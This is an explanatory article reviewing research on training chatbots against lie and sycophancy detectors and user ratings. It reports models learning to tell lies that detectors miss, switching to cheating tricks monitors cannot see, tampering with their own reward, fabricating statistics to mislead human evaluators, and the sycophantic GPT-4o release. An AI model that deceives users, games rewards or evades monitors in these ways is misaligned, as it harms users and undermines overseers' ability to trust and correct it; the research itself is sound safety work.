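Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these choices, both starting from a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred replies. The on-policy method trains a reward model on the choices and optimises the policy against it with GRPO, which Eshuijs and colleagues also used. The off-policy method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the prewritten pairs, without a separate reward model. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to classify the trained models' replies as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human judgements 91% of the time.

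### When lying should stop paying

Let $p$ be the true positive rate. If the detector caught a random share $p$ of all lies, the average reward for lying would be

$$-1 \cdot p + 2\,(1-p) = 2 - 3p$$

The truth gets a reward of 1, so lying would have the lower expected reward once $p$ exceeded one third. If the reward model learns from the labellers' choices and can't distinguish missed lies from caught ones, the threshold is a true positive rate of about 38%, at which lies would win half of their comparisons with the truth. By either calculation, a detector that caught half of all lies would be good enough.

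The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie and the developer has 120,000 replies to label. Cundy and Gleave estimate that a detector trained on 300 lies could catch 80% of the rest, for a total of 18,000 expert checks. If the experts instead checked 18,000 replies at random, they would catch 15% of lies, and lying would still earn 1.55 on average. With the detector, lying would earn −0.4, provided the model didn't adapt to it.

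On-policy training did lead to adaptation. With GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. In one case the rate was 57%. If the detector had caught lies at random, they would have earned an average reward of only 0.29, yet 93% of the trained model's replies were lies. When the true positive rate was 95%, only 8% of replies were lies.

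The one-third calculation fails because it assumes that the policy's lies are a random sample. GRPO reinforces the replies with the highest reward, which include the lies the detector misses. As training goes on, these make up a growing share of the policy's lies, and each receives a reward of 2 regardless of how many of the original lies the detector caught.

Suppose the reference policy tells the truth 95% of the time and the detector catches 90% of its lies, so that missed lies make up 0.5% of replies. Cundy and Gleave normally used a KL penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 10. A missed lie earns 1 more unit of reward than the truth, so by the odds formula, training to the optimum would multiply its odds relative to the truth by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Missed lies would then outnumber truthful replies by more than 100 to 1. If the detector caught only 70% of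 lies, the ratio would be about 350 to 1, so the more accurate detector would make almost no practical difference.

The detector's accuracy made a great deal of difference in the experiment, so training with an accurate detector can't have reached this optimum. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model never learned to recognise missed lies as a separate group, because an accurate detector leaves few of them in the data. They tested this with a better-informed reward model, trained on the rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices. As they expected, training then needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest policy. This reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. The policy's deception rate fell much more steeply over the same range, from about 90% to about 25%, and they doubt that the reward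 model's errors explain the whole drop.

If their explanation is even partly right, an accurate detector gives only fragile protection against lying. It makes the incentive to tell undetected lies harder for the reward model to learn but doesn't remove it, so a more capable reward model might still learn it.

### The KL penalty and off-policy training

With a mediocre detector, the weight of the KL penalty largely determined whether the policy became honest. At a true positive rate of about 70%, weights below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as the weight rose. The formula also predicts a turning point, at a weight of about 0.24 in the invented case above. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the weight mattered much less. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention later work that put a deception probe into the reinforcement-learning reward and found that a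 sufficient KL penalty also prevented evasion there.

A KL penalty can only preserve the honesty that the reference policy has. The original Llama model gave deceptive replies to 22% of the test questions, often when the lie was trivial or when, according to the background information, someone was forcing the assistant to lie. The reference policy was a fine-tuned copy of this model that did not lie at a substantial rate.

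Models trained off-policy were deceptive in under 25% of replies at realistic true positive rates, and here the KL penalty had no clear effect. One model trained with DPO and a detector that caught 82% of lies was deceptive in 15% of its replies. If it had lied as often as the labellers preferred the lie, the figure would have been 23%. Cundy and Gleave conclude that DPO learns roughly how much the labellers favour lies overall but is largely unable to adapt to what the detector misses, because the model never generates its own replies during training.

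Developers who train on user ratings will find it hard to take advantage of this. If they repeatedly release the latest model and train on its conversations, they are training on-policy, and Meta found with its chat characters that fresh conversations make training more effective. DPO also tends to give weaker results than on-policy methods on ordinary tasks, so a developer who used it to gain honesty would probably end up with a less capable assistant.

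Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, off-policy methods, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. They expect these factors to matter on other data too, but they don't expect the exact point at which a policy turns dishonest to be the same. A developer therefore can't treat a 75% true positive rate as a safe minimum for a different product.

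Another limitation is that every pair in the dataset contains one true and one false reply, with no measure of how useful the true one is. Real ratings mostly compare replies that differ in many ways at once, and a developer needs them to distinguish better honest replies from worse ones. The experiments can't show how much of that information the correction preserves.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

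A larger model makes a better lie detector because its internal activity separates lies from truths more cleanly. It should also make a better reward model, and so be more likely to learn which lies the detector misses. To find out which effect is stronger, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty weight during training to hold each model's divergence from its reference policy near 0.15, because a fixed weight would have let models of different sizes diverge by different amounts.

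When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. For Llama, this downward trend was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend at 90% and above. Below those rates, the evidence for Llama depends partly on single runs of the largest model, and Qwen showed no significant trend.

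Larger reward models favoured missed lies more strongly when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. Deception still fell with size because the larger reference policies had lied less to begin with. The researchers compared the strength of the two influences across 14 sets of experiments and found no significant difference in 12 of them. So the improvement with size depends at least as much on a more honest starting point as on better detection. This is more encouraging for a developer who already has an honest model than for one trying to repair a dishonest model.

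A rate of 14% is also high for a detector that misses only 1% of the lies in the dataset. The figure includes only lies that an evaluation detector with one fixed threshold does not flag. It excludes detected lies, although the researchers describe these as generally rare at high true positive rates. At these rates, the larger models still had less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before it, so on balance the training made them more honest.

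The detector worked less well on unfamiliar data. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on replies written by other models, then used it to label replies by the model under training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful replies when set to a high true positive rate. In another test, they trained the detector on a different set of questions. It still led to about as little undetected deception as the original detector, but for Qwen models it flagged over 30% of truthful replies when it caught 90% of lies. They regard the need for representative training data as probably the biggest obstacle to using the method. This obstacle is considerable for a chatbot with millions of users, since nobody has a labelled set of lies covering everything people talk about.

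False alarms are expensive if an expert has to check each one. A cheaper version skips the checks and gives every flagged reply −1, whether it is true or not. In Cundy and Gleave's example, this would have saved 48,600 checks. Their preliminary tests gave mostly honest policies at true positive rates of 80–90%, but deception rose again at rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise. In their experiments, the cheaper version did about as well as the standard one, with 10–20% undetected deception at true positive rates of 90% or more. It still worked when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of truthful replies. This is surprising because false alarms lower the average reward for honesty. Neither study fully explains why they sometimes do so little damage.

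### Random and systematic errors in other tasks

Before these studies, Papadatos and Freedman penalised sycophancy detected by a probe in comments about poems that users said they liked or disliked. A model wrote up to 32 comments, and a reward model picked the best. When there were more comments to choose from, the chosen comments depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less with the probe's penalty. A second reward model reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. The probe needed only about 400 training examples, some of which taught it not to treat agreement with a correct user as sycophancy.

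Like the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues, this test only selected among replies from a fixed model. It shows that the probe tracked sycophancy well enough to improve the choice of reply, but a fixed model can't learn a kind of sycophancy that the probe misses.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes training a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen against detectors. In a coding task, the researchers simulated detectors by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real probes and judges whose accuracy before training was similar or higher.

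The one-third calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random, and in this experiment the averages do predict the outcome. With the 90% detector, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real detector with the same accuracy gives weaker protection because its errors follow a pattern that training can find.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which real detector would work. Four language-model judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and allowed less cheating. A separate judge was only a partial safeguard. When one judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same replies. A developer who keeps a monitor in reserve, as Cundy and Gleave advise, therefore can't assume that it will detect everything the training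 detector misses.

The task most relevant to user ratings was a medical chat in which patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A reply earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with the physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. Although honesty earned a higher reward, the model still became more sycophantic, presumably because agreeing is easier than working out the diagnosis. A simple probe penalty did not help. The researchers then lowered the threshold for flagging, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and removed flagged replies from training instead of penalising them. This reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, but slightly reduced accuracy. A more capable judge, with the same lower threshold and easier questions, reduced sycophancy as much without any loss of accuracy.

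Similar changes had more mixed results when the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including many facts. A better judge with a lower threshold prevented the increase in invented facts, whereas the best probe reduced it only slightly. The probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model began to invent more facts.

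Models cheat less on easier problems because they are more likely to earn the reward honestly. Without a detector, every run on the hardest coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. The booking assistant's task was the hardest in this respect, because no honest reply could earn a high rating. Heavier penalties also reduced cheating, up to a point. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and set to its heaviest level, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

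Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and detectors can check that reasoning too. Studies that trained models against these detectors also found that misbehaviour can continue while becoming harder to see.

### Does penalising the visible form weaken the hidden one?

The probes in DolusChat could detect every kind of lie at least some of the time, whereas the judge in the booking experiment rarely recognised steering at all. Ward and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of the second situation. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program and could cheat in several ways, only one of which the detector could recognise. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the recognised trick in 2.0% of attempts and one of the unrecognised tricks in 1.6%. When training penalised detected cheating, the recognised trick disappeared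 and the unrecognised one rose to the 26% mentioned earlier. The size of the penalty made little difference. In six smaller test environments, removing flagged attempts from the training data also led to high rates of unflagged cheating.

The result fits the odds formula, but it doesn't show how common such replacement is, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail.

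*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the same puzzle task, tested a penalty based on correct labels for every kind of cheating. With this penalty, a similar model's genuine performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. Removing every example of cheating from the data before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero for the whole run. The main difference from Ward and colleagues' experiment is how much of the cheating the detector covers, so their result is not an argument against penalties in general.

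The researchers also found a better use for their incomplete detector, which involved adding two sets of artificial neurons to the model. Training on attempts that the detector flagged changed only the first set, while training on all other attempts changed both. Because flagged attempts kept their reward, training did not push the model towards a different trick, and it used the one the detector recognised in up to 38% of attempts during training. When the researchers then deleted the first set of neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

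In this case, recognising one trick was enough to prevent all of them. In some of the smaller environments the model used unrecognised tricks during training, and deleting the neurons largely removed those as well. This suggests that recognised and unrecognised cheating had partly relied on the same changes in the network. The method sometimes reduces performance on the task, and it fails if what the network learns from flagged cheating has too little in common with what it learns from other cheating. Nobody has yet tried it on manipulation of users or with a language-model judge as the detector. For the booking assistant, it would mean letting the model lie about failed bookings during training and then deleting the neurons through which it had learned to lie. Whether this would also remove steering depends on how much lying and steering have in common inside the network, which nobody knows.

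Penalising one misbehaviour can also reduce another that grew out of it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, beginning with sycophancy. Some of the models then tampered with their own reward, which the training had never taught them to do. Retraining the models not to be sycophantic made tampering less common but did not end it, so a developer could not rely on penalising the obvious misbehaviour to remove the more serious one.

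Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that training a model to game a coding reward made it more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. They also found that a detector trained on one kind of task helped to suppress gaming in others. Better detection of one form of gaming can therefore reduce another, as it did with Ward and colleagues' added neurons, but a plain penalty may not be the best way to do this.

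*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then begun to misbehave more generally. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026), later safety training on ordinary chat-like prompts reduced misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests. Up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, which a developer who tested only conversations would have missed.

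Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, and remove the instruction afterwards. The reasoning is that the model learns to cheat when it has permission rather than to be dishonest in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique when training Claude.

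Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether misbehaviour remains after such remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code alone makes models misbehave in many unrelated situations. With flawed code making up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful or deceptive answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but this rose to 22% when it was prompted to format its answers like code. Training on flawed code first and then on 10,000 ordinary chats reduced misbehaviour with the code-like prompt to about 0.4%, which was still several times the rate without it.

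Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment behind. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When it had learned from its own replies (on-policy training), it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions under a harmless instruction with similar wording or under an opposite one. Under the original training instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's replies. On-policy training was safer here, unlike in the lie-detector experiments, because there was no detector whose gaps the model could exploit.

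These experiments used supervised training, not ratings or reinforcement learning, and the remedies usually reduced misbehaviour even when the prompt resembled the harmful data. But they support the idea that Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned to treat safety prompts and dependent users differently, so a test of any correction should include the situations where manipulation was originally rewarded.

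A developer can also keep updating the correction during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a method that looks for new signs of gaming in the model's replies as it trains and adds penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let training run longer before quality declined, and the final replies were better than those from training with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same discoveries did not prevent the gaming. The method can respond only to behaviour that the model has already begun to show and that something recognises as a problem. In the booking experiment, steering had appeared before anyone introduced a veto, and the judge still let it through.

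## Studies with human raters and users

The training experiments described so far used simulated raters. Williams and colleagues told a language model that users dislike errors, and Cundy and Gleave set in advance how strongly labellers would prefer an undetected lie to the truth. Studies with people can test whether real raters favour agreement, overlook well-disguised errors and give an assistant lower ratings for delivering bad news.

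### How much raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model learned to predict the workers' choices from these features. It predicted 71% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful replies.

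Strong training can enlarge even a mild preference like this one, according to the odds formula. But when the user is wrong, a reply that agrees usually has to be less truthful, so the raters' preference for agreement conflicts with their preference for truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between a reply that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. A reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and scored the endorsement above the correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

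The reward model's preference depended heavily on how the honest reply was worded. When the reply gave a correction without explaining it, the model preferred the endorsement 95% of the time. Training an assistant to explain its corrections might therefore reduce the incentive to agree, without requiring a detector.

The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. If Shapira and colleagues are right that users are more biased raters than independent people, the users would have chosen the endorsement more often. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies to their own prompts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin in favour of the more validating reply rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 points in high-stakes ones. Among the paid workers of HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. Even so, the winning and losing replies were equally agreeable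 in 52% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, so something else must have decided those votes. Real raters favour agreement, but much less consistently than the simulated gameable users did.

### Training that makes errors harder to notice

Raters who prefer the truth can still reward a false answer that looks true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters by ordinary RLHF and tested how well people could judge their answers before and after. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators were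 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they earned more for correct judgements.

The training rewards only approximated these evaluators' judgements. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators rely on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

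| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the question task with the reward based on judgements of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become careless. Most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and reward).

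These results fit Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, because the models looked better to people, who also overestimated them more. Human evaluators can also become worse at detecting errors as models are trained. They caught about 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards.

The models became more convincing in several ways. In arguments, they invented authoritative-sounding statistics and stopped contradicting themselves, which had previously revealed many wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's. The trained model had never seen the evaluators'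 tests, so what it had learned from two simple tests carried over to similar ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the problem, since reinforcement learning with accurate rewards did not have the same effect. The result also supports improving the ratings, because rewarding correct answers works better than rewarding answers that seem correct when a developer is able to check them.

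The researchers then tried a probe that others had designed to catch deliberate deception. They first tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a certain cue appears. The probe scored 99.3% at separating good from bad behaviour, on a scale where 50% is chance. It did little better than chance on the models trained by RLHF, even after the researchers had improved it and searched for the best settings. One possible reason is that a model trained to insert flaws on cue has an internal signal for doing so, whereas a small model that writes a convincing but wrong program may contain no sign that the program is wrong.

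This failure shows that a detector's good score on deliberately deceptive models is weak evidence of how well it will handle errors that ordinary training has made persuasive. Other probes might still work. Cundy and Gleave trained theirs on thousands of labelled lies of the kind they wanted to catch, while the probe here came from a generic contrast between true and false statements about being an AI.

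### The same advice in a neutral tone

Evaluators in these tasks judged answers to other people's questions, and each question had a right answer. But users often ask for advice about their own lives, where a reply can mislead them without stating anything false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines this case.

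The study first measured how often 11 widely used AI systems affirmed a user's past or planned actions, counting only replies that took a clear side. On ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the systems did so about 48 percentage points more often. The systems also affirmed 51% of users whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and 47% of actions that involved deception, illegality or other harm. Overall, the paper reports that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to mean percentage points, not a ratio.

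The comparison depends on whom the systems should resemble. People on the forum reply to pass judgement, unlike a friend or an editor. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

The effects on users don't depend on that baseline. In three experiments, 2,405 participants received either affirming or disapproving replies about a personal conflict. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI system over eight rounds of chat. Those who received affirmation became more convinced they were right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point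 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the system more, and were more likely to say they would return to it. Training on such ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to make amends.

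One of the experiments varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Some of its 804 participants read a warm, human-sounding version, and others read a neutral, machine-like version that took the same side. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not change how much affirmation influenced either. It also did not significantly affect quality ratings or people's intention to return. The one exception was that affirmation raised trust in the system's integrity less when the tone was warm.

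This finding matters for partial corrections because warmth and flattery are easy to detect. If neutral affirmation gets the same rating and has the same influence, a penalty on gushing replies leaves neutral affirmation with its advantage over honest criticism. The chatbot would sound more sober, but its users would be no better off. A detector might do better if it checked for missing content, such as the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies more often leave out.

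Neutral wording may even make affirmation more persuasive. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by affirmation, and many described the affirming systems as fair or honest. In an example from Stanford's (2026) account of the research, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the system replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. A detector that looked for praise might easily miss that reply.

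Chatbots can also mislead people without taking their side in a dispute. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies affected them much as confirming evidence did, making them more confident but bringing them no closer to the truth. Confirming examples can all be true, in which case a detector of false claims would not flag them.

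None of this is evidence about training yet, because Cheng and colleagues set each reply's tone with written instructions and did not train a model on their participants' ratings. In their discussion, they conjecture that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. If a network had learned warm wording and affirmation together, a penalty on the wording might also reduce affirmation. Similarly, in Ward and colleagues' experiment, deleting the neurons for one kind of cheating removed other kinds. The lack of a statistically significant result also does not rule out a small effect of tone.

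The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. It is therefore unclear from their ratings whether people reward affirmation or only punish disapproval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) partly addresses this with a study in which participants used an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one, or one of two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective assistant lower for respect and satisfaction than any of the others, but did not rate the sycophantic assistants significantly differently from the ordinary one. Training on ratings like these would discourage a model from becoming more critical but would do little to make it flatter more. That is only mildly reassuring, since the ordinary assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested already affirmed users far more often than people did.

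*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that ChatGPT was sycophantic and responded by using it only for practical tasks. If such users also stop rating conversations about personal matters, the remaining ratings of those conversations will come disproportionately from people who like being affirmed.

### Rating after the consequences

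A developer can ask users to rate a reply after they learn what came of it, instead of looking for manipulation in the reply itself. Liang and colleagues did this with their simulated shoppers. They call the method *hindsight simulation* because another language model simulates the outcome of each purchase.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, so the assistant can raise the rating by raising those expectations. In hindsight simulation, a model predicts the outcome without access to the conversation. The assistant can still affect the outcome by changing what the customer buys, but it can't make a bad product look good after the purchase. A false claim that leads to a bad purchase therefore loses its high rating, even if nobody recognises the claim as false. Hindsight changes the reward for every reply whose consequences the customer sees, whereas a penalty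 lowers the reward only for manipulation that a detector can recognise.

The customer may have to wait some time for those consequences. Let $\gamma$ be how much the benefit at each step counts relative to the step before, and let all benefits per step lie within a range of width $w$. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

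$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,w}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Looking far enough ahead therefore solves the problem of late consequences, but only if the rater eventually sees them.

The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people. Each participant had a shopping requirement, consulted one of the models, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

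| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first row is relevant to the booking experiment, whose simulated users all disliked errors. These shoppers gave the more honest assistant almost the same immediate rating as the misleading one. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.05, so the study can't show whether people rate honesty slightly lower or no lower at all. It does suggest that the simulated travellers were unusually harsh, but these shoppers had no money at stake, and hearing that a television lacks a feature is milder news than hearing that a flight booking has failed.

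Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Training on those ratings would therefore not have corrected an assistant that talked customers out of suitable purchases. The same might be true of the booking assistant if it persuaded travellers to stay at home.

In one of the paper's examples, a similar gap in what customers learned led to a failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the description of a third, at $584, did not say. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $584 model had them. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only suitable one and did not mention the $770 model. The simulated customer learned only about the machine they had bought, so they had no reason to lower their rating for the omission. They were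 still much better off with a suitable machine, which scores 0.81 on the study's measure of benefit, than with an unsuitable one, which scores −1. But hindsight had only let the customer discover a false claim about the machine they bought, and the assistant could still leave out a cheaper alternative without being detected. In other runs, the researchers showed customers full information about every option, which brought ratings and real benefit closer together.

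Simulated consequences can also be wrong. To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model the assistant was based on. With one training method, the final benefit was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 after training with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one. The simulator's errors do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so training doesn't reward attempts to cause them.

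This protection does not cover errors that consistently favour one kind of advice. If a simulator always predicted that cancelled trips cost nothing, training would favour talking people out of travelling, even though the assistant had not influenced the prediction. A shop can check its simulator against product specifications, but a developer would have far less to check it against for advice about a marriage or a career, where the important consequences might take years to appear.

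The 200 participants tested the trained models, but a language model provided the ratings used for training. In a separate check, that language model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all 10 shopping scenarios. This supports using it to simulate user ratings for simple purchases with a stated requirement. But 10 scenarios are too few to reveal unusual users, and Williams and colleagues found that a small minority of such users can teach a model to manipulate.

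### What people do, and for how long

Most of these studies measured opinions and intentions after a single session, and people may not act on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated advice from a language model well above advice from a person (3.72 against 2.63), but neither kind significantly affected their confidence in their decisions or changed their behaviour when their choices carried an incentive. This is in some tension with the strong effects on conviction that Cheng and colleagues found, although advice in general may influence people less than being told that they were right in a quarrel. The gap between ratings and behaviour is a problem for training because a rating can go up without the advice helping the user.

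Repeated use might strengthen the effects or weaken them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, and the researchers found the effect stated in the title. One study randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) mentions a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues. Trials of this length can detect early changes in attitude, but people use chatbots for months or years.

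The AI systems in these trials also did not learn from the participants. No published study appears to have retrained a chatbot on its own users' ratings with a correction in place and then checked whether it still misled those users. It is therefore not known how people's ratings would change as the chatbot adapted to them. Users might learn its habits and discount them, as Lang and colleagues' model allows, or they might come to depend on its approval and rate honest replies lower than they did at first.

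## What released chatbots show

Companies train chatbots on their users' reactions but rarely publish the results. OpenAI and Meta have each described one case. OpenAI changed several things at once and withdrew the model within days. Meta varied only the weight of the user rating and measured the effect on live traffic.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of its model GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

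OpenAI's reward combines many signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The new version did well in most of OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives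 before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its tests missed this, but it is less sure about the cause. In a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account gives an "early assessment" that the changes may together have increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compares the model with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the role of user ratings is suspected but not established.

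The suspicion is plausible because a combined reward can suddenly favour a different reply when the weights of its signals change. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores 1 point higher overall. Once it makes up more than 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, although neither signal's scores have changed.

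The episode provides little evidence about partial correction. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that a penalty on obvious flattery had pushed the model towards something subtler, and the flattery was so obvious that the company withdrew the model within days. The episode is better evidence that users' approval can lead a company to release a sycophantic model when its release process has no test for sycophancy.

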